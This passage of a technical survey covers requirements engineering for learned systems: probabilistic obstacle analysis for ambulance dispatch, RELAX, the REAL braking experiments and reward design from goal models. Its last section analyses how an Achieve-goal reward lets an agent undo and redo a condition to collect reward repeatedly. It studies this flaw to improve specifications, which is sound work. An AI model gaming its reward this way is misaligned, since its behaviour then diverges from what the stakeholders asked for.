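- If either obstacle can cause O by itself, P(O) = 1 − (1 − P(O1) × P(O | O1)) × (1 − P(O2) × P(O | O2)).

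In van Lamsweerde's example, an ambulance is outside its familiar area in 20% of cases and has no working satellite navigation in 10%. When both happen, it gets lost 95% of the time, so P(lost) = 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.019. Traffic jams and breakdowns raise the probability that a mobilised ambulance arrives late to about 4.3%. After including the problems in earlier steps, he calculates a 92.8% probability of satisfying the top goal. The standard requires 95%, so the severity is 2.2 percentage points.

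The rules that multiply two probabilities assume that the two events are independent. Van Lamsweerde argues that the subgoals of a complete refinement with no redundant parts are independent. Satisfying one subgoal does not logically guarantee or rule out satisfying another, but the two can still be statistically dependent, because a single event such as a snowstorm can make both fail.

Shared causes of failure are especially dangerous when one component is a backup for another. In the mine, Letier and van Lamsweerde found that the same sensor started the pump and triggered the alarm that warned of pump failure. Suppose the pump and the alarm each fail in 1% of emergencies. If the failures were independent, both would fail in 0.01% of emergencies. If a faulty sensor causes all the failures, both fail in 1%, 100 times as often. A team that uses one model to check another could have the same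 problem if both models were trained on the same faulty labels.

### A more accurate predictor with worse results

Suppose the hypothetical travel-time predictor has two versions, A and B. All the figures here are invented. The service correctly locates the call with probability 0.98, and the crew leaves on time with probability 0.95. Predictor A has a lower mean absolute error than predictor B (1.0 minute versus 1.4 minutes), but 10% of the ambulances chosen with A's help are too far away, compared with only 4% for B.

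If these three steps are independent and nothing else goes wrong, the probability that an ambulance arrives within 14 minutes is the product of their success rates:

| | Predictor A | Predictor B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean error | 1.0 min | 1.4 min |
| Call located | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Crew leaves on time | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Chosen ambulance close enough | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| Goal satisfied | 84% | 89% |

Predictor A has a lower mean error, but with B, ambulances would reach about 56 more callers in every 1,000 on time. This can happen because the mean counts every minute of error equally. A might be half a minute out on nine journeys in ten and underestimate the tenth by 5.5 minutes, giving a mean error of 1.0 minute. The large underestimates make distant ambulances look close. B might usually overestimate by a minute or two, which does less harm as long as the software still finds an ambulance.

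Analysts can also use the equation from the top down, as Letier and van Lamsweerde suggest, to derive requirements for the parts. If the service has to satisfy the goal for 95% of calls, training alone could not achieve this, because even a perfect predictor would reach only 0.98 × 0.95 ≈ 93%. If crews left on time in 98% of cases, the service could meet the target as long as no more than about 1.1% of the chosen ambulances were too far away.

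Snow could make the steps dependent. Suppose it affects 10% of calls. In snow, crews leave on time in 68% of cases and B's choice is close enough in 78%, while both figures are 98% in other weather. The averages are still 95% and 96%. The goal's overall probability is now about 90%, slightly higher than before because the two failures affect the same call more often. But in snow, the probability is 0.98 × 0.68 × 0.78 ≈ 52%. The multiplication rule gives nearly the right average but doesn't show that the service fails almost half the callers in snow.

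### Uncertainty about the probability

The figures at the bottom of a goal model are usually estimates. *Handling Knowledge Uncertainty in Risk-Based Requirements Engineering* (Cailliau and van Lamsweerde, 2015) distinguishes physical uncertainty, such as the chance that a sensor breaks, from knowledge uncertainty, which is how unsure people are about that chance. Engineers can reduce physical uncertainty by changing the system, and knowledge uncertainty by collecting data or consulting more experts.

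Their method replaces each single estimate with a range. For instance, an expert might give a middle estimate of 2.7% for how often a smoke detector fails in a fire, with a low of 2.4% and a high of 3.0%. The analysts also ask each expert about quantities with known values. In one example, a temperature sensor's true failure rate is 4.4%, and one expert's range is 2.3–2.8% while the other's is 4.1–5.2%, so the second does better on this question. One of the two ways of combining the experts' estimates gives more weight to experts whose ranges are accurate and narrow.

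A computer then repeatedly draws a value for each obstacle from its range and calculates the probability of the top goal. The calculation tracks obstacles that occur in several branches of the model, so it handles such shared causes correctly. Analysts do have to notice a shared cause and include it. The results form a distribution, which the method describes with two measures:

- Violation uncertainty is the probability that the goal's true satisfaction rate is below the required one.
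- Uncertainty spread measures how far below the requirement the possible rates lie.

For a learned component, much of the knowledge uncertainty comes from the limited size of the test. Suppose predictor A made 10 choices that were too far away in a test of 100, and predictor B made 4. A's true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 5% to 18%, and B's from about 1% to 10%. These ranges overlap, so the service could not yet be confident that B is better. With 100 and 40 errors in 1,000 choices each, the ranges would be about 8–12% for A and 3–5% for B, which do not overlap.

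Suppose the service requires success in 90% of calls and knows the other two probabilities exactly. B meets this requirement only if at most 3.3% of its choices are too far away. If the service considers all error rates equally plausible before the test, B's violation uncertainty is about 75% after 4 errors in 100 choices and about 90% after 40 in 1,000. The observed error rate is 4% in both tests, but the larger test gives the service better grounds for rejecting B.

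Cailliau and van Lamsweerde applied the method to ambulance dispatch in Brussels, using a model with 71 goals and 47 lowest-level obstacles. Five experienced paramedics estimated missing figures. To protect confidentiality, the published values are fictitious but realistic. The top goal was certain to miss its required 95%, partly because the model left out all countermeasures to obstacles. Four obstacles, including cancelled mobilisations and data terminals that crews had switched off, were each more than 90% certain to cause a violation. Another 14 were certain not to cause one on their own. Eighteen had a wide enough spread that the analysts needed to refine them or ask more experts.

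The result can help a team decide what to investigate first, but the estimates can become outdated. In *Software Requirements Engineering*, Cailliau (2018) therefore extends the approach so that it monitors obstacles while the system runs, updates their probabilities and chooses new countermeasures. A learned predictor would need this extension when traffic patterns change.

A distribution also can't reveal mistakes in the structure of the goal model. *Towards a Research Agenda for Understanding and Managing Uncertainty in Self-Adaptive Systems*, which Weyns, Calinescu and colleagues wrote after a 2023 seminar, notes that most research addresses unknown parameter values, while little addresses models that represent the world inaccurately. If ambulance crews often lose five minutes looking for the right entrance and the model doesn't include that obstacle, better estimates for the other obstacles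 won't correct the result.

### Goals that wait for evidence

Before developers have trained a model, they may have no useful estimate. *Evidence-driven Requirements Engineering for Uncertainty of Machine Learning-based Systems* (Ishikawa and Matsuno, 2020) addresses this by making experiments part of the goal model. As Yamani and colleagues describe it, analysts begin with estimated scores for how much each part contributes to the goals above it. A lowest-level goal stays "unproved" until experiments are done, then becomes "proved" if they confirm the estimate or "denied" if they contradict it.

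For the ambulance service, one such goal could be that at most 4% of chosen ambulances are too far away. The goal starts as unproved. The developers train a predictor on past journeys and replay old calls. If 6% of the choices are too far away, and the test was large enough to make chance an unlikely explanation, they mark the goal as denied.

A goal is "unproved" when nobody has the evidence to give a probability that it is satisfied, which is different from giving it a probability of 50%. If a parent goal depends on an unproved subgoal, the parent is unproved too, even if all its other subgoals have passed their tests. A project plan that assigns the missing model an accuracy of 95% hides the lack of evidence.

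The labels "proved" and "denied", like data realizability, apply only to a particular model, dataset and set of conditions. The team should record all three with each label and reassess the goal after retraining.

Bennaceur and colleagues list three types of change that can follow a denied goal. The team can adapt the specification (for instance, with new data or a different decision threshold), revise the requirement, or make the domain assumptions more explicit. The ambulance developers could collect data on more journeys, ask the service to accept 6%, or restrict the predictor to dry weather. If they restrict it, the service will need another way to choose ambulances when it rains.

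The method can also save effort if a team calculates whether a goal is feasible before running experiments. With the invented figures above, even a perfect predictor could not reach the 95% target, so an experiment showing that the predictor meets its own goal would not make the parent goal feasible.

### Requirements that tolerate deviation

A system can temporarily relax some requirements without serious harm. The requirements language RELAX lets engineers mark these requirements explicitly. Whittle, Sawyer and colleagues (*RELAX*, 2009) designed it for systems that adapt their behaviour while running, because engineers can't list every situation such a system may face.

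One example is an office that synchronises the contacts on Alice's devices when she arrives and every 30 minutes afterwards. The relaxed version requires synchronisation "as early as possible" after she enters and "as close as possible to" every 30 minutes. If the network fails, the system can postpone the task instead of treating the delay as a violation. Each relaxed requirement also records:

- ENV: the relevant facts about the environment, such as Alice's location
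- MON: what the system can monitor, such as motion sensors
- REL: how it infers the former from the latter
- DEP: which other requirements the relaxation affects

Analysts first identify the requirements that must always hold, which they treat as invariants and do not relax. In the ambulance service, "never mobilise an ambulance without a crew" could be an invariant. "Update each ambulance's location as close as possible to every 30 seconds" could be a relaxed requirement, with a DEP entry recording that the travel-time predictor depends on these locations.

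RELAX defines its flexible phrases with fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be true to a degree between 0 and 1. For example, a definition of "roughly 2" might give 2 a degree of 1 and let the degree fall steadily to 0 at 1.5 and 2.5. The number 1.75 is then roughly 2 to degree 0.5. The number is known and only the boundary of "roughly" is vague, so this degree is not a probability. Whittle and colleagues reject purely probabilistic logic because, although it can express how likely the system is to meet a time limit, it cannot express that the limit itself is vague.

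This flexibility makes relaxed requirements hard to test. Under the formal definition of "as early as possible", the degree of satisfaction falls as the delay grows but never reaches 0, so even a very long delay technically conforms. To be able to reject a system, a team has to add a limit, such as a maximum of two minutes between location updates.

Whittle and colleagues encountered a similar problem in their case study of a smart home for Mary, a 65-year-old woman. They describe a minimum liquid intake as life-critical, yet relax the requirement because the home could tolerate a temporary lapse in monitoring it. Their relaxed version adds that the system must ensure the minimum "eventually", which sets no deadline. "Within the same day" would protect Mary better. The study shows that people can write requirements in RELAX, but it used a concept document rather than a running home, and the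 researchers made the decisions that stakeholders would normally make.

A learned component with a relaxed requirement still needs a performance threshold. "Detect as many food packages as possible" lets Mary's fridge keep working with incomplete information, but it doesn't specify whether finding 60% of the packages is enough to plan her meals.

### Conflicts between softgoals

Some apparent conflicts disappear once analysts separate softgoals from behavioural goals. For Bennaceur and colleagues' self-braking car, safe crossing is a behavioural goal and smooth braking is a softgoal. Analysts therefore consider smoothness only when choosing between designs that achieve safe crossing, so they don't have to weigh it against collisions.

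Two softgoals can be harder to reconcile. The NFR framework connects design options to softgoals with contribution links, which are marked from "++" to "--". A team can use them to see who benefits from each option and which side effects need attention. But when one option has a "++" where the other has a "--", the rules for combining the marks often leave the higher-level softgoal undetermined.

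Numbers make a result possible but don't necessarily make it meaningful. Letier and van Lamsweerde illustrate this with two dispatch options:

| Softgoal | Option A | Option B |
|---|---|---|
| Fast call taking | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Fast allocation | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Accurate allocation | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Ambulance availability | 0.3 | 0.5 |

The first two rows contribute to fast mobilisation, which has a weight of 3, and the last two to mobilising an ambulance close by, which has a weight of 5. If both rows in each pair count equally, A scores 0.40 and B about 0.53. If fast allocation counts nine times as much as fast call taking, A scores higher, with 0.49 against about 0.44. These scores do not correspond to anything that happens to a caller, and Letier and van Lamsweerde object that nobody can check whether such weights are correct, even after the system is in use.

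Measurable consequences give stakeholders something more useful to discuss. Suppose a tool for finding suspicious passages has three possible settings, and the material contains 1,000 relevant passages. These figures are invented:

| Setting | Recall | Precision | Relevant passages found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New model, low cut-off | 0.95 | 0.40 | 950 | 1,425 |
| New model, high cut-off | 0.84 | 0.80 | 840 | 210 |
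| Old model | 0.80 | 0.75 | 800 | 267 |

The team can discard the old model without consulting anyone, because the new one with a high cut-off is better on both measures. It then has to choose between the new model's two cut-offs. The low one finds 110 more relevant passages but flags 1,325 more in total, which would take investigators an extra 44 hours to read at two minutes each. A goal model can link those hours to other work the agency would have to postpone, but someone responsible for that work has to decide whether the 110 passages are worth the delay. If the team chose the cut-off with the highest F1 score, it would be making that decision without consulting them.

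Fairness and accuracy can conflict. For example, an ambulance service might receive 1,000 emergency calls, 900 from the city centre and 100 from an outlying district. With one predictor, ambulances arrive in time for 95% of central calls and 60% of outlying ones, or 915 calls in total. With another, the figures are 92% and 80%, or 908 in total. Under the second predictor, ambulances reach 20 more outlying callers in time and 27 fewer central ones. Contribution links can record that the second predictor improves fairness and lowers the overall on-time rate, but they can't determine whether the service should accept that trade-off.

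The service could turn fairness into a behavioural goal, such as timely arrival for at least 75% of calls in every district. This would exclude the first predictor and make the requirement testable. Stakeholders would still have to choose the threshold, and people in both areas have a stake in that choice.

The conflict may also come from the available models rather than the goals. If the first predictor does badly in the outlying district because it was trained on few journeys there, more data might raise that district's figure to 80% without affecting the centre. The service should check this before asking anyone to accept a loss.

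When a real conflict remains, earlier research offers ways to change the conflicting goals or negotiate over them. *Resolving Goal Conflicts via Argumentation-Based Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* adds structured arguments to a method for weighing evidence for and against the alternatives. The arguments improved the quality of the analysis but took more time. For a learned component, the figures are worth recording along with the arguments. If a retrained model reduces the investigators' extra reading from 44 hours to 10, the agency may want to reconsider a decision to use the high cut-off.

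## Failures as obstacles to goals

First drafts of a goal model tend to be too optimistic because they assume that every person and device behaves as expected. In such a draft, a mobilised ambulance always reaches the scene. In obstacle analysis, a part of KAOS, analysts look for conditions under which a goal would fail and then change the goal model to deal with them. Van Lamsweerde and Letier recommend doing this before anyone designs the software, when analysts can still reassign a duty or choose a different design.

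For a learned component, engineers discover many of these conditions only when they test the trained model. A framework called REAL therefore starts from failed tests and works back to the goals.

### What counts as an obstacle

A condition O is an obstacle to a goal G, given the known domain properties Dom, if it meets two requirements:

1. **{O, Dom} ⊨ ¬G.** Whenever O occurs, the goal fails.
2. **{O, Dom} ⊭ false.** O does not contradict the domain properties.

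The symbol ¬ means "not", and ⊭ means "does not entail". The second requirement means that the domain allows at least one sequence of events in which O occurs. Obstacles include accidents, mistakes and deliberate attacks.

To show why the second requirement is necessary, van Lamsweerde and Letier describe a device that should raise an alarm whenever it is running and its pressure is too low. An analyst might propose the obstacle that the alarm stays silent at low pressure during start-up, and that at some moment the device is running, starting up and low on pressure. This would violate the goal, but the analyst can discard it because the device cannot be running and starting up at the same time.

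A set of obstacles O₁ to Oₙ is complete if the goal holds whenever none of them occurs:

{¬O₁, …, ¬Oₙ, Dom} ⊨ G

An analysis might assume that an aircraft's wheels turn whenever it moves along the runway. Three obstacles to this assumption are that the wheels are not out, that they are blocked, and that the tyres are skimming over water. This set is complete only if Dom also contains the statement that the wheels of a moving aircraft turn when none of these three conditions holds. Someone who knows about aircraft has to confirm that statement. Completeness therefore depends on what the analysts know about the domain, and if they are wrong about it, a formally complete set can still omit obstacles.

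### Working back from a negated goal

In the London model, an ambulance that is mobilised within 11 minutes' drive of an incident should intervene there within 11 minutes. To find obstacles to this goal, analysts first negate it:

◊ ∃a, inc: Mobilized(a, inc) ∧ TimeDist(a, inc) ≤ 11 ∧ □≤11m ¬Intervention(a, inc)

The box means "at every moment for the next 11 minutes". The whole formula means that at some point a nearby ambulance is mobilised but does not intervene within that time.

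The analysts then look for conditions that must hold for the ambulance to intervene in time. Van Lamsweerde and Letier use two. The ambulance must stay mobilised for this incident until it intervenes, and its remaining driving time must keep falling. If a condition is necessary for success, its absence guarantees failure, so negating each condition gives a more specific obstacle. This procedure is called regression, and analysts can repeat it to find causes of the causes:

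- The mobilised ambulance does not arrive in time
  - It does not stay mobilised for the incident
    - The crew confuses the location
    - The crew forgets the destination
    - Someone cancels the mobilisation
  - It stops or heads in the wrong direction
    - It breaks down or has an accident
    - It gets stuck in traffic
    - It gets lost, in unfamiliar territory or on a diversion

The result depends on the domain properties being true. The condition that driving time must keep falling is too strict, because an ambulance six minutes away can wait a minute at a junction and still arrive in time. Stopping therefore meets the first requirement for an obstacle only because the model of the journey is idealised. A more accurate obstacle would be that the ambulance stops for too long.

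Analysts can also check a list of obstacles for gaps. They describe the case in which the goal fails even though none of the listed obstacles is present, and check whether the domain properties rule it out. For instance, a patient may not receive equipment they critically need because the ambulance carries too little of it. If that is the only obstacle listed, the remaining case is that the equipment is on board but the crew doesn't use it on the patient. This can happen, perhaps because the equipment is out of order or the crew has the wrong information about the patient, so it belongs on the list.

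Van Lamsweerde and Letier offer two shortcuts for deriving obstacles formally. One is a library of patterns that they verified with a proof tool, so analysts only have to fill in the conditions. The other is a set of informal prompts. For example, if a responsible party needs a piece of information, the analyst asks whether it could be missing, late, outdated or confused with something else. The prompts are easier to use but don't guarantee a complete set of obstacles. Analysts should start with the goals at the bottom of the model, where the obstacles are most specific, and search most thoroughly for obstacles to safety and security goals.

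In the London case, the resulting obstacles covered the problems the inquiry had reported, including radio blackspots and crews who did not press their status buttons. They also covered problems that could have occurred but did not, such as an unreadable printed order. This is weak evidence that the method would have predicted the failures, because van Lamsweerde and Letier had built the goal model from the inquiry's report. When they applied the method to a standard meeting-scheduling problem, it produced all 17 obstacles that Colin Potts, who introduced the concept, had found informally, and about a dozen more.

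### Ways to resolve an obstacle

Analysts can eliminate an obstacle, make it less frequent or limit its consequences. One obstacle behind many of the failures in London was that crews took a different ambulance from the one on the printed order. The main strategies would lead to different changes:

| Strategy | Possible change |
|---|---|
| Weaken the goal | Require only that some ambulance sets off for the incident |
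| Reassign the duty | Let crews choose the vehicle, and send orders that do not name one |
| Prevent the obstacle | Stop an ambulance from leaving the station unless its data terminal shows an order |
| Change the domain | Leave the location off the printed order, so that crews can read it only inside the allocated ambulance |
| Reduce the obstacle | Reward crews for taking the right ambulance, or penalise them for taking the wrong one |
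| Mitigate the consequences | Have crews report the swap to the radio operator, who corrects the records |

Another strategy is to restore the goal after it has failed. For example, the software could detect that the allocated ambulance has not set off and allocate another. Analysts can also leave a minor obstacle unresolved if dealing with it would take more effort than it is worth.

Van Lamsweerde and Letier distinguish two kinds of mitigation. Weak mitigation secures a less demanding version of the failed goal. For example, someone who can't attend a meeting at least sends their excuses. Strong mitigation secures the parent goal even when the subgoal fails. If more water enters a mine than the pump can handle, an alarm that gets the miners out still prevents them from drowning. Strong mitigation is valuable for a learned component because a team can protect the parent goal without knowing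 how to stop the component's errors.

A resolution can create new obstacles, so analysts have to repeat the analysis for every goal they add. For example, if the printed order omits the location and the data terminal breaks down, the crew doesn't know where to go. Van Lamsweerde and Letier advise against choosing a resolution too early, since an obstacle that seems minor may turn out to threaten other goals. They prefer the resolution that deals with more obstacles when two cost about the same. Estimates of each obstacle's probability and severity can inform the choice.

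### Learning revised goals from traces

Weakening a goal can require changes elsewhere in the model, because the parent goal may no longer follow from its subgoals. *Risk-Driven Revision of Requirements Models* (Alrajeh, van Lamsweerde and colleagues, 2016) presents a program that automates both the revision and these further changes. The program starts from a goal model, domain properties, an obstacle and two sets of traces (sequences of events and states), one in which the obstacle occurs and one in which it does not. It uses inductive logic programming to find the fewest edits that make every goal hold in all the traces. Constraints require matching edits in related goals.

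One example is a handbrake that releases when the air conditioning speeds up the motor. The goal at fault is that the motor speeds up only if the driver has pressed the accelerator. After engineers added an electronic handbrake button and a controller to the domain properties, the program replaced the accelerator with the button in six goals, which took six deletions and six additions. But pressing a button does not speed up the motor, so a second round replaced the motor's speed with the state of the controller. In the final model, a driver who wants to set off presses the button, and the controller releases the brake. The program could not have proposed this solution without the engineers' additions.

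In the London model, Alrajeh and colleagues considered an ambulance that breaks down. The program proposed three ways to weaken the goal that a mobilised ambulance intervenes in time. The goal could apply only to:

- an ambulance that is not broken down at the moment in question
- an ambulance that never breaks down
- an ambulance that does not break down before it intervenes

They prefer the first. The second is unrealizable, since no party knows whether an ambulance will ever break down, and the third does not cover cases in which the ambulance never intervenes. The program also changed five other goals. One of them now requires the service to mobilise an ambulance that is not broken down, which restores part of the duty removed from the weakened goal.

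The preferred version still has a gap. In the trace the engineers supplied, the ambulance breaks down at the moment it is mobilised. If it set off in working order and broke down on the way, the revised goal would apply to it and would fail. The engineers would need to supply such a trace and run another round. Gaps like this can remain because the method's main guarantees cover only the supplied traces, and would extend to the whole domain only if those traces fully characterised it.

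The program also counts edits, which is a poor measure of what stakeholders lose. A single edit could exempt the service from reaching anyone at night. Stakeholders therefore still have to decide which revised models they can accept.

### Obstacles to a learned component

An analyst can begin in the usual way by negating the accuracy goal of the hypothetical travel-time predictor. The resulting obstacle is that the predictor estimates at most 11 minutes for a journey that takes longer. In the London case, van Lamsweerde and Letier stopped at a similar point for the vehicle location system. They knew too little about its internal workings to go further, and they could resolve the obstacle without knowing why the system reported wrong locations. For a learned predictor, the cause of an error matters more because it determines which data the developers should collect.

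To continue, the analyst needs conditions that must hold for a prediction to be right. A few are easy to guess, such as that the roads have not changed much since the training journeys. But for a complete set of obstacles, somebody would have to assert that the prediction is right whenever the roads are unchanged, there is no snow and certain other conditions hold. No one can vouch for such a statement about a trained model the way an engineer can vouch for one about the wheels of an aircraft.

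Failed runs can help reveal obstacles to a system's goals. *Generating Obstacle Conditions for Requirements Completeness*, by Alrajeh, Kramer and colleagues, presents a method for finding them. According to Bennaceur and colleagues, the method can derive candidate obstacles from successful and failed traces. Their own framework, REAL ("Requirements Engineering for mAchines that Learn - and Fail"), applies the idea to systems with learned components.

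### From a failed test to a repair

REAL treats a failed test as a counterexample to D, S ⊨ R. The system S violates the requirement R in a particular scenario D(θ), even though the scenario is one that the system should be able to handle:

D(θ), S ⊭ R

Engineers find these counterexamples and respond to them in four steps.

A grammar defines what a scenario may contain. In the self-braking car example, each scenario combines an actor, an environment and a behaviour, such as a child crossing from left to right in fog. An evolutionary algorithm generates scenarios and runs them in the driving simulator CARLA. To produce the next generation, it favours scenarios that lead to collisions, late braking or unnecessary braking. Every scenario follows the grammar, so engineers can trace a failure back to named features of the scene.

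A failure counts only if the scenario is physically plausible and within the car's intended operating conditions. Bennaceur and colleagues count failures in 50% fog, which they consider plausible on real roads, but not failures in extreme fog.

Engineers group failures into obstacles by looking for features the failures share. In the braking example, they found three groups: pedestrians who look small, pedestrians who stand out poorly because of their clothing or a cluttered background, and pedestrians in fog. The distinction between small pedestrians and fog affects the repair. A child in clear weather is visible, so the detector should find the child. In fog, the assumption that the pedestrian is visible may not hold.

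**Choosing a repair.** REAL distinguishes four layers at which engineers can make changes:

| Layer | Possible repair for the self-braking car |
|---|---|
| Data | Add examples of children to the training data |
| Model | Use a larger detector or a different decision threshold |
| System | Brake gently when the detector is unsure |
| Requirement | State the visibility limit and the braking guarantee explicitly |

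Some of these repairs correspond to the older strategies. Gentle braking is a strong mitigation, because the car may still stop in time even if the detector has not confidently identified the pedestrian. A visibility limit weakens the requirement on the car. After each repair, the engineers search for failures again, because a change at one layer can cause problems at another. Bennaceur and colleagues found that a larger detector with different thresholds missed fewer children but made the car brake unnecessarily more often. They do not claim that the cycle always ends with a system that meets its requirements.

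The formal definition of an obstacle fits learned components imperfectly. REAL keeps the condition that an obstacle implies the failure of the requirement, so small size is an obstacle only if the car fails for every small pedestrian. But a detector might miss one child and recognise another of the same size. Small size would then make failure more likely without guaranteeing it, and engineers would have to estimate by how much.

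Anunnaki, a framework that Langford, Zilberman and Cheng published in 2024, also uses goal models and obstacle analysis for learning systems. According to Bennaceur and colleagues, Anunnaki adapts a system to uncertainty in its environment but does not use failures to refine the requirements. With REAL, engineers could conclude from a failure that the requirement was wrong.

### The braking experiments

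Bennaceur and colleagues began with a small version of YOLOv5, an object detector, that they had trained on a general collection of images. They varied a few features of the scene at a time:

| What varied | Simulation runs | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian, clothing, direction and place | 25 | Unreliable detection of adults and children |
| Adult or child | Not reported | Consistent failure to detect children confidently enough to brake |
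| Distance and crossing direction | 15 per combination and type of pedestrian, 120 in total | Failures at short distance, including with an adult |
| Brightness and contrast of clothing | 15 with adults, 15 with children | Late braking for an adult in bright clothing; unreliable detection of children |
| 50% fog | 5 with adults, 5 with children | All children missed; some adults detected late |

They then tried repairs at different layers:

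| Repair | Result | Simulation runs |
|---|---|---|
| Larger detector | Accuracy score up from 0.47 to 0.55; processing time up 28%, from 5.62 to 7.22 ms; late braking at short distance | Not reported |
| Further training on 1,000 labelled examples of children | Collisions down from 100% to 0% in normal weather; successful braking in 50% fog up from 0% to 100% | Not reported |
| Further training on 50 labelled failures | Confidence up by less than 5%; failures with children and fog remained | Not reported |
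| Cautious braking, without retraining | Collisions with children down from 100% to 8% | 25, with 2 collisions |

The accuracy score is mean average precision, which reflects both whether the detector finds objects and how closely it outlines them. Cautious braking starts gently when the detector's confidence that a pedestrian is present reaches 30%, and becomes full braking above 85%. It also eliminated the failures involving adults whose clothing varied in brightness. A fifth repair, at the requirement layer, set explicit limits and thresholds but was not tested separately.

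With the larger detector, the car braked late despite the detector's better average score. Bennaceur and colleagues attribute this to the longer processing time, but that explanation is doubtful. The larger detector takes 1.6 milliseconds longer per image, and a car at 50 km/h travels about 2 centimetres in that time. Even if the controller waited for ten images before braking, the car would travel only about 22 centimetres further. The larger detector may have recognised pedestrians too late for some other reason, in which case a faster computer would not help.

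Cautious braking gave the most informative result for an engineer who can't retrain the detector. The detector had registered some of the children with too little confidence to trigger the brakes, and the controller could use those weak signals. However, 2 collisions in 25 runs are compatible with a true collision rate from about 1% to 26%. Bennaceur and colleagues also don't report how often the car braked unnecessarily at the 30% threshold. Such braking might annoy passengers and endanger the drivers behind even if the car avoids children, so the effect on smooth braking needs to be measured too.

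Adding 1,000 training examples produced a large improvement, but we can't tell how precisely it was measured without knowing the number of test runs. If the new test in fog had five runs with children, like the first one, five successes would be compatible with a true success rate as low as about 48%. The added examples also came from CARLA, the simulator used for the tests. The result therefore supports the diagnosis that the detector had seen too few simulated children, but it doesn't show that the car would brake for real children.

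### How much REAL contributes

Bennaceur and colleagues conclude that the car needed coordinated repairs across several layers, but their figures support a weaker conclusion. Additional training alone eliminated the reported collisions in normal weather and made braking successful in 50% fog. They mention remaining failures related to clothing and bad weather, which could justify adding cautious braking, but they do not say how many there were. They also give no collision rate for a car with both repairs, so it is unclear how much cautious braking would add to the extra training.

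The experiments also can't separate the benefit of REAL from the benefit of the repairs. An engineer who saw the car hit children in every run would probably add children to the training data without drawing a goal model. Bennaceur and colleagues acknowledge that they did not isolate the effect of REAL or compare REAL with another requirements process. They present REAL as a structure for selecting and evaluating repairs. The example shows that engineers can use it this way, but not that they would choose worse repairs without it.

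Researchers could test this by giving two groups of engineers the same faulty car, simulator and budget for tests and labels, and having only one group use REAL. They would then measure collisions and unnecessary braking in scenarios that neither group had seen, including some that the original grammar could not produce, such as a dog entering the road. The published software supports richer scenarios, including pets and running pedestrians, but the reported experiments do not test them. Engineers can extend the grammar after each discovery, but they can't use it to estimate how many kinds of failure they haven't thought of.

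The experiments covered one simulated car with one learned component, and the researchers grouped the failures by hand. They suggest that a larger study could use software to group similar traces, as DYNASTO, a testing tool for autonomous driving, already does. This could make the grouping more consistent, but people would still have to judge which failures are acceptable. The researchers made these judgements themselves because no stakeholders or practitioners took part in the evaluation.

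The admissibility filter makes those judgements especially important. If a car fails in dense fog, engineers can improve the car or declare that dense fog is outside its intended conditions. The second option restores D, S ⊨ R without changing what happens on the road. Someone must then be responsible for enforcing the new limit, for example by equipping the car to measure visibility and not drive when it is too low. Enforcing the limit is a new goal with its own obstacles, such as a fog sensor failure.

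## Translating goals into reward functions

Engineers can repair a pedestrian detector with more labelled examples, but a program that learns by acting needs a reward, which engineers usually design by hand. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Wan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a simulated walking robot that earns points for surviving and moving forward and loses points for effort. *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes this work as slow trial and error, because engineers must retrain the program after every change.

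A goal model already records what stakeholders want, so it could be a better starting point for a reward function. Compiling a requirement into a reward means applying a fixed rule that sets how much reward each event earns. The rule is correct only if the behaviour with the highest total reward is also the one that best satisfies the requirement.

### Rewards for Maintain and Achieve goals

*Optimal by Design* (Elrakaiby, Spoletini and Nuseibeh, 2020) defines such rules for 14 types of requirement that extend the goal patterns of KAOS. Its example is a robot waiter. An engineer describes the restaurant with variables, such as the robot's location and the status of each table, and lists the robot's actions, the events outside its control and the requirements. Actions have costs and can fail. For example, moving from the dining room to the kitchen has a cost of 10 and succeeds 80% of the time.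 Each requirement has a reward that reflects its importance.

From this description, the software builds a Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, the probability of each outcome of an action, and a reward for each step from one state to the next. It then calculates the policy (a rule that selects an action in every state) with the highest expected value of

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

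Here rₜ is the reward at step t, and the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.98, a reward of 100 that arrives after 50 steps counts as about 36. The software requires all the probabilities in advance. Elrakaiby and colleagues leave reinforcement learning to future work, but a learning algorithm could use the same rewards.

| Type of goal | Example | When it pays | Sample run |
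|---|---|---|---|
| Maintain | Stay in the dining room | On each step that starts and ends with the condition true | The robot is there at times 0, 1, 2, 4 and 5 but not 3, and earns the reward three times |
| Achieve | Table 1 pays | On each step that changes the condition from false to true | Two groups of customers pay, one after the other, and the robot earns the reward twice |
| Conditional Achieve | Take table 1's order if the customers have asked to order | On the same change, but only while the goal is in force | The customers ask, the robot takes the order, and it earns the reward once |
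| Achieve with a deadline | Be at table 1 within 4 steps of the request | On reaching the table before the countdown ends | The robot earns the reward if it arrives on step 3 and nothing if it arrives on step 5 |

The plain Maintain and Achieve rules need only the states before and after a step. A conditional goal also depends on earlier events, which a Markov decision process can use only if the state records them. Elrakaiby and colleagues therefore add a status variable for each requirement to the state, so each requirement becomes a small state machine.

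The goal of taking table 1's order starts as inactive. When the customers ask to order, its status changes to "in force". When the robot takes the order, it receives a reward of 100 and the status returns to inactive. A cancellation condition, such as the customers leaving, also makes the goal inactive, but without a reward. For a goal with a deadline, the status is a countdown that starts at 4 and drops by 1 at every step. If the robot is late, it gets no reward but is not penalized.

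In 100,000-step runs of a simulated restaurant, the calculated policies satisfied more goals per step than a controller that followed each plan to its end unless an action failed. The test counted much the same events that the policies are rewarded for, so it is good evidence that the optimisation works but weaker evidence that customers would get good service.

### Earning the same reward twice

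In KAOS, reaching the target condition once is enough to satisfy an Achieve goal, but an Achieve requirement in *Optimal by Design* gives a reward every time the condition becomes true. A program that can make the condition false again can therefore collect the reward repeatedly.

Suppose the reward is 1, γ is 0.9, and the program achieves the condition on every second step and undoes it in between. It earns

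1 + 0.9² + 0.9⁴ + … = 1 / (1 − 0.81) ≈ 5.3

Achieving the condition once and leaving it alone earns 1, so the best policy is to keep undoing it.

Elrakaiby and colleagues illustrate their construction with a small example that allows this loop. Action a costs 10 and makes x true 80% of the time, and action b costs 5 and makes x false. The requirement is to achieve x if x is false, with a reward of 100. The condition "if x is false" offers no protection, because b puts the requirement back in force. With γ = 0.9, let V be the expected total when x is false and W the expected total when x is true:

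V = −10 + 0.8 × (100 + 0.9W) + 0.2 × 0.9V

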